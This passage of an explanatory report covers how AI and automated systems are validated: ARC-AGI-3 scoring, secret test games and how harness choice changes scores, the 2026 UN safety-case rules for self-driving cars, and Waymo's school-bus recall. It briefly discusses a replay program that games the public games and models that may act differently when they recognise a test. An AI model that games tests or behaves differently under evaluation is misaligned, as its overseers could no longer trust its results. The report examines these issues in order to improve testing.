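An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The foundation stops it at five times the baseline, where completing the level would earn 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%.

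To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game passed this test, not that an average person could solve them all.

The foundation has changed the baseline since the launch in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best result among ten players. By April, it was roughly the median result among those who had completed the level. If five people finished a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 actions, an AI that needed 40 would have scored 36% under the old rule and would score 56% under the new one. Readers can allow for the change because both rules are public.

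### What the foundation shows and what it withholds

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which run on their makers' computers. The last 55 are for a competition, and only a few trusted partners have access to them.

| Part of the validation | Open to everyone | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Scoring formula, test program and model settings | |
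| Choice of games | Design rules and the human entry test | |
| Coverage | Number of games and the general skills they require | Which game mechanics the secret games contain |
| Results | Scores, costs and recordings of models playing public games | Recordings that would reveal secret games |
| Test cases | 25 games | 110 games |

To show why it doesn't rank models on the public games, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying moves that people recorded. The program has learned nothing about solving games and would be useless in a new one.

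ARC Prize runs the verified tests itself. Under its testing policy, it accepts donations from AI companies but gives donors no access to secret games and no influence over results. It discloses the donors, and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing that company. It also tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, which limits the kind of selection in the example of the 20 networks.

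### Why one model scored both 70.3% and 100%

No leading model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, a later model from OpenAI. By the end of July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores near 100% followed in September, but with a different setup.

The harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and it determines what the model can remember. In the official harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, lost its reasoning after every action in this harness.

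The second setup, called the provider adapter, uses memory functions designed by the model's maker. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

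The November figures come from an ARC Prize announcement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The run with the perfect score also cost less, at $4,100 compared with $24,200 for the standard run. The adapter lets the model reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which helps explain the lower cost. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best standard score.

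Both scores are valid. The standard setup compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the score with the adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's memory functions, which any developer can use.

Scores reported without their setups can put two models in the wrong order. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol in both columns of the table, but someone who heard only that Sol had scored 98.2% and Astra 70.3% would conclude that Sol was much better.

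News reports made a similar mistake in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many of them compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, achieved with a harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, achieved in the standard setup. The Next Web had made the same comparison itself. In the standard setup GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement on 7.8%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% figure without naming the setup. ARC Prize promised to label the two kinds of result, but its results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same unlabelled column.

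The 99.9% was also the best of six adapter runs at different levels of reasoning effort. The six averaged 98.3%, and the best run did not use the most effort, so luck may have contributed a little. Readers can see this because ARC Prize published all six runs.

Scores from setups built around known games warrant even more caution. Researchers at Duke University developed one such setup while working with a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

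### Keeping the cases secret and the rest open

A tester can publish the method, the rule for drawing cases, the coverage and the results while keeping the individual cases secret. For cars, an assessor could publish, for example, the 1,024 combinations of driving conditions described earlier and announce that it will draw 50 at random, weighted by how often each occurs in traffic. The carmaker would not know which 50 would be drawn, or on which street a cyclist would appear.

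A maker could still prepare for this test by making its car safe in all 1,024 combinations, which is what the public wants. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, measures how well a model copes with something new, so even general practice on similar games makes the result less valid. The foundation therefore designed the secret games to be unlike the public ones and does not list their mechanics, but a car assessor has no such reason to hide what its test covers.

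The cases need to stay secret only until the test is over. The assessor could then publish the 50 drives, with the failures, and draw new ones for the next version. To prove that it had not swapped any drives after seeing the results, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the list before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from the list, and any change to the list would almost certainly produce a different code. Once the list was public, anyone could recalculate the code and compare.

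This secrecy is almost the opposite of RDW's, which withheld results from the public but agreed to tell Tesla about specific tests in advance. Hiding cases from the maker protects the test, which is one reason for authorities to choose tests themselves, but withholding a failure rate from the public doesn't give the test that protection.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

When ARC Prize tests a commercial model, the secret games pass through the company's computers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, but it acknowledges that some games may leak over time, which is why it calls the set "semi-private". Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept to the agreement.

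The competition protects the secret test cases better because entrants hand over software that can run offline, but this only works for developers who are willing to hand over their systems. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning team scored 72.56%.

An independent panel of academics also oversees the foundation. When ARC Prize announced the panel in November 2025, it said the members would "audit and validate" its methods. The current policy describes a high-level review that does not cover each result. A stronger arrangement would let panel members pick a few results at random and rerun the tests behind them on the secret games.

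ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, and treats a narrowing gap as a warning. A leak of the semi-private games would narrow the gap if models normally do better on the public ones. But according to the policy, the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder, so models should already do better on the semi-private games, and a leak would widen the gap. The foundation's paper, however, describes the public games as easier. Outsiders cannot check which description is right because they cannot play the semi-private games.

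They can at least see the contradiction, because the foundation publishes so much else. They can also see that the policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, although the best standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098. Neither discrepancy proves that a score is wrong, but the foundation should explain both.

Errors inside the secret games are harder to find. The human tests should catch a game that nobody can win, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score confirms that all 55 semi-private games are winnable. But the tests could miss an unintended shortcut, which would raise scores without causing complaints. To guard against this, the foundation has a program play at random and aims to reject levels that it wins more than once in 10,000 attempts, though first levels may be easier. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. Readers can judge whether that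 is acceptable, but for the secret games they depend on the foundation's own checks.

### From puzzle games to real work

A model with a perfect score on 55 games could still fall short in up to about 5% of games of the same kind, according to the rule of three, which assumes the 55 were a random sample. The foundation chose them by design and human testing, so this limit is only a rough guide.

The larger limitation is that the games differ from real work. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not regard the scores as proof of human-level general intelligence. A wrong move in a game wastes a few actions, whereas an agent with access to a company's accounts could pay the wrong supplier. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants. ARC-AGI-3 was not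 meant to measure that, since its games have no user.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if they have never seen its cases. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices would need to test it on realistic invoices, including ambiguous requests and payments it should refuse. The company could keep those invoices secret from the agent's maker and still tell its customers how many the agent got wrong.

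## The 2026 United Nations rules: what manufacturers must show regulators

Makers of self-driving cars will have less choice about what they disclose than ARC Prize, which decides for itself how much of its test to publish. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards, approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Both require manufacturers to open their validation to inspection, mainly by authorities and assessors rather than the public.

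### Two instruments with the same technical core

The rules cover systems that do all the driving within a defined operating domain. These include driverless cars and motorway systems that let the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. The rules don't cover Tesla's FSD (Supervised), because its driver must always watch the road.

Countries needed two instruments because they belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference:

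| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which also recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may adopt, adapt or leave |
| Who reviews the safety case | The approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |

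The UN Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives them six months to do so. Until the regulation takes effect, it is a draft, and no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for the UN Regulation.

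A vote on 24 June established the Global Technical Regulation. Twelve parties voted in favour, including the EU, China and the United States, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online archive of vehicle regulations. The vote did not change any country's law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should now start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also reports that China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the text.

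### How good is a "competent and careful" driver?

The car must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The second requirement seems stricter than Waymo's benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, but someone has to define it in numbers.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and brakes at 7 m/s². It stops within 27.7 metres if the driver reacts after one second, but needs 34.6 metres if the driver takes 1.5 seconds. An automated car that needs 31 metres does worse than the first driver and better than the second, and a manufacturer could describe either driver as competent and careful.

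A British proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determined and applied this level. It accepts different approaches, such as comparing the car with a model driver or defining the behaviour expected of such a driver. An authority could then challenge a choice such as a 1.5-second reaction time, but passengers could do so only if someone published it.

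### The safety management system

The authority examines the manufacturer's safety management system as well as the car. This system is the set of procedures the manufacturer uses to control risk, including those that determine who can stop a software release and how a supplier learns that a sensor has to work at −20°C. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the system must cover a vehicle from development to use on the road, with periodic internal and external audits. The auditors therefore see the company's procedures, organisation and supplier relationships, and they return after the cars are on sale.

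The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, complained to NHTSA that the January draft did not specify how often audits should take place or what qualifications auditors need. It also objected, correctly, that rules about a company's processes do not set a minimum level of safety. An audit would not reveal that the car mistakes cyclists for signposts, though it might reveal that nobody at the company has the authority to delay a release.

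### A safety case for a left turn

The safety case has to connect the company's work to the car's behaviour. The manufacturer makes claims about safety, supports each with evidence, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. It also has to describe the system and its operating domain. Where cars need approval before sale, as in the EU, the authority reviews all this first.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. In countries that drive on the right, an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The manufacturer claims that, on streets where traffic travels at up to 80 km/h, its car will always complete this turn at least two seconds before the next oncoming vehicle arrives.

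The argument is that two seconds will remain if the car starts to turn only when the nearest oncoming vehicle is at least seven seconds away, and finishes within five. At 80 km/h, a vehicle covers about 156 metres in seven seconds, so the car also has to detect vehicles at that distance. This gives three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car detects oncoming vehicles at 160 metres | Track tests with cars, lorries and motorcycles, by day and night, in dry weather and rain |
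| It waits unless the nearest vehicle is at least seven seconds away | 20,000 simulated turns with traffic at up to 80 km/h |
| It finishes the turn within five seconds | 1,000 turns on public roads, the slowest of which took 4.6 seconds |

The car could still turn into a motorcyclist's path, even though the numbers are consistent and every test may have gone well. Suppose a van waiting to turn left from the opposite lane hides a motorcyclist approaching behind it. The car detects no oncoming vehicle within seven seconds and starts to turn. The motorcyclist emerges 30 metres away at 50 km/h and arrives in 2.2 seconds, while the car is still crossing.

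This objection defeats the claim because the argument assumed a road is empty if the car sees nobody on it. Another 20,000 simulated turns with a clear view would not help. The manufacturer would have to either make the car wait until it can see 156 metres of empty lane and then test it with hidden vehicles, or remove such junctions from the operating domain.

The quality of a safety case thus depends on how thoroughly people search for objections to it. The January draft required an independent review, but according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation it did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The carmakers want to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. Such reviewers know the system well and can see all the data, but they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who wrote the argument. An outside reviewer, such as a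 motorcyclists' association, would probably have thought of the van sooner.

### Simulators, test tracks and public roads

Most of the evidence for the second claim comes from a simulator, so the manufacturer also has to show the authority that the simulator is credible. One way is to repeat some simulated runs with a real car. Suppose engineers do this for 50 of the left turns and find that the real car's margin is up to 0.6 seconds smaller than the simulator predicted. A simulated margin of 2.0 seconds could then be as small as 1.4 seconds on the road. The manufacturer would have to improve the simulator or claim a smaller margin. If all 50 runs took place on dry asphalt, the comparison would provide little support for simulated turns in the rain.

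The January draft even required records of the qualifications of each person who works on the simulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this excessive and wants assessors to focus on whether the results are reliable. The objection is reasonable, because comparing the simulation with a real car gives assessors better evidence of reliability than staff qualifications do.

Tests on tracks and public roads make up the rest of the validation. A separate guidance document will explain how to interpret the requirements, without adding new ones. It was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Proposals for it, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, show what an authority might look for:

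- To judge coverage, the authority could consider the surroundings, the car's abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules together. The European Commission's proposal acknowledges that none of the four is enough alone.
- People who take part in tests should resemble the expected users and should not all be engineers. Tesla's European study, with its professional drivers, would have had trouble meeting this expectation.
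- If the car collides with something during a test and its driving system contributed, the manufacturer should analyse the cause and show before approval that it has dealt with it.

The proposals are less definite about how many tests are enough. For tests of what the car does when it can no longer continue normally, the Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Manufacturers would instead justify the number and choice of scenarios in their own words. By the rule of three, 30 random tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, while 3,000 lower that bound to 0.1%. An assessor who accepts a well-written justification for 30 tests therefore accepts a much weaker guarantee than 3,000 would provide.

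### The authority's own tests

After reading the safety case, the authority may run confirmatory tests. The January draft made these tests optional for each country under the Global Technical Regulation. The Commission's proposed guidance would let assessors derive scenarios from the safety case and test the system inside, at the edge of or outside its operating domain. They could also run tests in the manufacturer's simulator, but a fault in the simulator would then affect both their results and the manufacturer's.

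Confirmatory tests are too few to prove that a car is safe, but they can show that the manufacturer's figures are wrong. Suppose a manufacturer reports that its car mishandles one in 1,000 turns past a waiting van, when the true share is one in ten. If the authority tests 30 such turns, the chance that it sees at least one failure is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If the manufacturer's figure were correct, the chance of any failure in the 30 turns would be only 3%, so a single failure would be a good reason to doubt the safety case. The check works best if the manufacturer does not know the turns in advance, for the same reason that ARC Prize keeps its games secret.

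The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests auditing the manufacturer's own tests as a less burdensome alternative. An audit could reveal missing records or a badly chosen sample, but it would be less likely to show that the tests omitted a situation nobody at the company had considered.

### Reports after release

Manufacturers must monitor their cars after release, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Some reports are periodic, while others follow a particular occurrence. The reporting thresholds in the January draft included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. Carmakers objected that a pharmacy visit for a bandage might count as medical attention, and that minor sensor damage can leave an automated car unable to drive.

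Low thresholds create extra work but make it easier to notice a pattern early. They cause confusion mainly when someone compares the counts with figures that use a different threshold, as Tesla did with airbags and tow trucks.

A data recorder in the car must store information for investigators. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. For the left turn, these images should show whether a van was blocking the view.

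Some dangerous events may still go unreported. When a car cannot continue, it is supposed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which usually means coming to a stop. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, argued in a paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the UN text requires a report if the car fails to reach this condition, but not if it reaches it in an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that stops across the entrance to a fire station has reached the condition, so the manufacturer need not report it under this heading. Waymo's crash statistics have a similar gap.

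Under the UN rules, the reports go to authorities. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes the crash reports it collects, which allowed the insurance institute to check Waymo's results. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants any new American reporting duties aligned with the existing ones to avoid duplication. This alignment would also suit outside researchers, as long as the reports remain public.

### Europe's limited experiment

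The EU has had rules of this kind since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles for certain uses, but the accompanying small-series scheme limits each manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type per year.

Eriksson argued in 2026 that such rules leave uncertainty unresolved at approval, so the experiment continues on the road. The arithmetic supports this if, for example, the first 1,500 vehicles are taxis that each travel 40,000 miles a year, or 60 million miles in total. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.65 deaths over that distance. The taxis would need more than four and a half years without a death to reach the 275 million miles calculated earlier.

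No approval procedure can avoid this uncertainty, but authorities can control how the vehicles are deployed. Limiting their number means an undiscovered fault affects fewer people, and good reporting may help somebody notice it. Pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to take part in this experiment, so they have a particularly good claim to see the results.

In March 2026, the EU lifted the limit for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps the car's speed at 30 km/h and lists the required tests. In one test, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and near the top of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require more scenarios.

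Even a published test can depend on a choice that outsiders cannot see. In this test, the manufacturer specifies the size of an object that represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If the system could not detect a crawling toddler, the manufacturer might specify an object the size of a standing child, and the car could pass. An alert authority could insist on a smaller object, because the regulation separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path. The public would need to know the object's size to understand what a pass means.

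### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, which is still in draft. Under the Act, the principles should ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make the roads safer overall. The first aim closely resembles the UN standard, but the second also requires evidence about traffic as a whole, such as whether stopped automated cars delay ambulances.

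In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can determine whether their vehicles comply. A safety case fits poorly into this system, because two competent assessors can disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations.

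According to Inside Global Tech, no US federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. NHTSA has finished a research project on how 81 existing safety standards could apply to automated vehicles with unusual designs. The research is useful for applying those standards to a car without a steering wheel, but it does not establish how well the car should drive. In January 2025, NHTSA acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for driving performance standards did not yet exist. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

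### Arguments or pass marks

Supporters of the UN approach argue that no fixed list of tests can cover everything a car will meet. A list could include the waiting van and still omit a waiting bus with a cyclist behind it. Manufacturers could also tune their cars to the list, as Volkswagen did with the emissions test. A safety case requires them to look for the dangers specific to their own design and operating domain. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The AAMVA (2026), an association of American vehicle administrators, also supports performance-based requirements.

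The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the Global Technical Regulation but wants measurable criteria before the United States implements it. It objects that the draft did not define the human driver used for comparison or specify how many "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios are sufficient. It also considers it impossible to guarantee that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", because a sensor can become obscured and other drivers are unpredictable.

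The carmakers are somewhat inconsistent in wanting firm numbers for what counts as safe while objecting to detailed requirements for how they demonstrate it. But they are right that vague criteria can lead two authorities to opposite decisions about the same car. Clear criteria would also help the public, because anyone can understand a requirement that a car travelling at 50 km/h in the dark must stop for a child-sized dummy.

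Regulators could require every car to pass a minimum set of fixed tests and use the safety case to look for dangers those tests miss. The European rules for automated parking already combine listed scenarios with additional ones at the authority's request. The authority should refuse approval if a car hits the dummy in a fixed test or if its safety case does not show how it would handle the hidden motorcyclist, even if it does well on the other.

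### What a closed file demands of the regulator

People who cannot read a safety case have to rely on the competence of the regulator that has read it, as with the Dutch approval of FSD. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, wrote that no jurisdiction currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisaged. The Alliance is not neutral, because it has an interest in avoiding review before sale. Governments could respond by publishing how many specialists they employ to assess safety cases and how long they spend on each one.

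Under the 1958 Agreement, countries would normally recognise an approval granted by another country's authority, so a manufacturer with an unacceptable system has the best chance of approval from the most lenient authority. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive approvals. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. People in the receiving countries therefore depend on experts whom their own governments did not choose.

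Authorities could test one another by planting mistakes in a safety case, much as engineers inject faults into software. They might plant ten mistakes, including a left turn that ignores hidden vehicles. Finding nine would give the public a reason to trust an authority's reviews without revealing anything about a real car, but an authority that found only three should not approve cars for other countries.

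Manufacturers have a serious reason to want some confidentiality. American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, and manufacturers fear that plaintiffs would use safety cases against them. Engineers who expect this may leave their doubts out of the safety case, which would make the regulator's review less effective. This is a reason to protect candid internal analysis, but not to conceal the final claims, the conditions covered or the number of failed tests.

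Even the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, suggests redacted public versions of submissions "where appropriate", alongside confidentiality agreements for reviewers. For the left turn, a public version could leave out the software and supplier names but include the two-second claim, the three smaller claims and the test results, so that a motorcyclist could read it in five minutes and ask about the van.

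The rules could still change to require this. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its list of provisions to improve already includes safety cases and in-service reporting.

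## Waymo's school-bus recall: checking a system again after an update

A regulator who approves a car's safety case has examined one version of its software, and the manufacturer may replace that version a few weeks later. Regression testing means testing again after such a change to see whether it broke something that worked. Waymo's robotaxis show how hard this can be. In autumn 2025, an update caused some of them to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo installed a fix and filed a recall, but violations continued. In November 2026, federal investigators opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

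### How an update made cars leave a stopped bus

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until its driver folds in the stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two requirements did not conflict until the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to make room.

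Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that had driven around the front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company installed a fix in all its cars between 5 and 17 November.

In Austin, cameras on school buses record drivers who pass illegally. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lawyers for the school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one case, the car drove past while a student was still in the road. Five of the violations occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The lawyers concluded that the updates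 were not working and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school.

Those five violations do not prove that the fix had failed, because all five cars may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* gives 14 November as the end of the period in which the 19 violations occurred, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. Only Waymo knew which version each car was running.

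A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence, because by then every car had the fix. The district told Reuters about the violation and said that Waymo refused to stop driving around schools. The AI Incident Database reproduces the Reuters article.

NHTSA had meanwhile asked whether Waymo would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. The cars had received the fix weeks earlier, so the recall didn't change them, but it required Waymo to describe the fault in a public document.

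In that document, Waymo attributed 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven were not among the 12. Waymo's report does not explain them. If they had other causes, a fix for this fault would not have prevented them.

When it announced the recall, Waymo said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That comparison covers pedestrian crashes in general, so it doesn't show whether the fix removed the school-bus fault, which had led to no known collisions.

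### The violations after the fix

By late January 2026, Austin's count had risen to 23, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The August release cannot have caused any of Atlanta's nine violations that happened before it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, reconstructed an Austin incident of 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

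In the August fault, the car's software classified the car as being in the way. In January, a human assistant gave the car wrong information, so even a perfect fix for the August fault might not have prevented the January one. A test of the car's software alone could also have missed the January fault, because the decision depended on the question the assistant received, the picture the assistant saw and the assistant's answer.

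On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the incidents that followed it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA wrote of "a large number" of incidents but did not give the total.

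Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, the incident rate could still have fallen a lot, because Waymo drove much further after the fix than before it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks when most cars had the faulty release, and 30 in the following 50 weeks. Waymo would have driven 18 million miles in the first period at 2 million miles a week, the rate NHTSA gave in October 2025, and 200 million miles in the second at 4 million miles a week.

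- With the fault: 20 / 18 = 1.11 incidents per million miles
- After the fix: 30 / 200 = 0.15 incidents per million miles

The rate would have fallen by 86%, even though 60% of the incidents came after the fix. With 20 incidents before the fix and 300 after, the rate would have risen by 35%. NHTSA's statement is consistent with both cases, so outsiders need the counts and the mileage to know whether the rate fell or rose.

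Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. Waymo discovered the 22 September incident through its own monitoring and received no citation for it. Schools are also closed for much of the summer.

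### Three words about the test

Waymo's only public description of how it tested the fix is the phrase "Following successful validation". It did not state how many encounters it simulated, whether it used real buses or how often the new version failed.

NHTSA demanded much more in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December. It asked for the software version in each incident, every relevant change since March 2020 with the versions before and after, and all tests with their criteria and results. It also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus. Waymo had until 20 January to answer and could request confidential treatment for business information.

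The investigators may therefore know how Waymo tested the fix, but parents and the school district do not. In a separate NHTSA inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply includes similar questions, but the answers are unreadable.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes Waymo as saying after the update that it was reviewing data on "various light patterns and conditions" collected with the Austin district. If Waymo still needed examples of how the buses' lights look, its first round of tests may have been too narrow. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous vehicles, criticises the company for continuing to drive near the buses during the review.

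### What 16 million miles can show

Tests and road miles are evidence about the software version that produced them. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If it released a new version every four weeks, each version would drive nearly 16 million miles before being replaced.

| Outcome | Expected in 16 million miles at the human rate | Expected at Waymo's published rate |
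|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.17 | No published rate |
| Crashes with an injury | 60 | 11 |

We can learn very little about a version's death rate from 16 million miles. By the rule of three, a version with no deaths over that distance could still have a death rate 17 times that of human drivers. Driving the 275 million miles calculated earlier would take about 69 weeks without an update.

Injury crashes are more informative. A version as dangerous as the human benchmark would stand out, with about 60 crashes instead of 11. If an update doubled Waymo's own rate, somebody would probably notice the increase. An increase of a quarter, from 11 to 13 or 14, would look like chance.

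The school-bus fault would not have shown up in either count. Cars running the faulty release probably drove around 15 million miles before they began to receive the fix, and Waymo knows of no collision that the fault caused.

Counting encounters with stopped buses would have worked better. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, as Blad reports. Suppose there are 3,000 a week, or 12,000 in the four weeks each version is driven. If a version passed none of those buses illegally, the rule of three would put an upper bound of one in 4,000 encounters on its failure rate. That would be strong evidence about how the version handles school buses, although the same four weeks would provide almost no evidence about deaths. But someone would have to check every encounter, and a version released in June might encounter hardly any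 school buses.

### When older evidence still counts

Discarding all earlier evidence at every update would be too strict. If Waymo changes the colours on the passenger's screen, the car should brake as well as before. Evidence about a behaviour carries over when there is good reason to believe that the change did not affect that behaviour. How much carries over therefore depends on the change:

| Change (invented examples) | Earlier evidence that still counts | What to test again |
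|---|---|---|
| New colours on the passenger's screen | Nearly all of it, if the screen cannot affect the driving computer | The screen, and its separation from the driving computer |
| A corrected map of one district | Driving elsewhere | Routes through that district |
| A new method of predicting other road users | Tests of the brakes and of detecting objects | Every decision that uses a prediction |
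| A retrained network for the whole driving task | Tests of unchanged hardware, and the maker's record with earlier updates | Everything the network does |

The August release belongs in the third row. Someone who knew only that Waymo had changed its predictions might have repeated tests of merging and crossing junctions but not thought to test a car already stopped behind a bus. The feature that made the car move was old and had worked acceptably around school buses until its input changed.

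Engineers can test whether an update has left a behaviour unchanged by running the old and new versions on the same recorded situations. Suppose they replay 5,000 encounters with stopped buses. If the two versions make the same decision in all of them, and the recordings are a random sample, the versions probably differ in less than 0.06% of such encounters. If they differ in 40, the engineers can examine those 40. They still have to allow for situations that the recordings don't contain, and a recorded bus driver can't react when the car does something new.

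This comparison also works only if the old version was good. If both versions wrongly drive past the same bus, their decisions still agree.

### Tracing a change through the system

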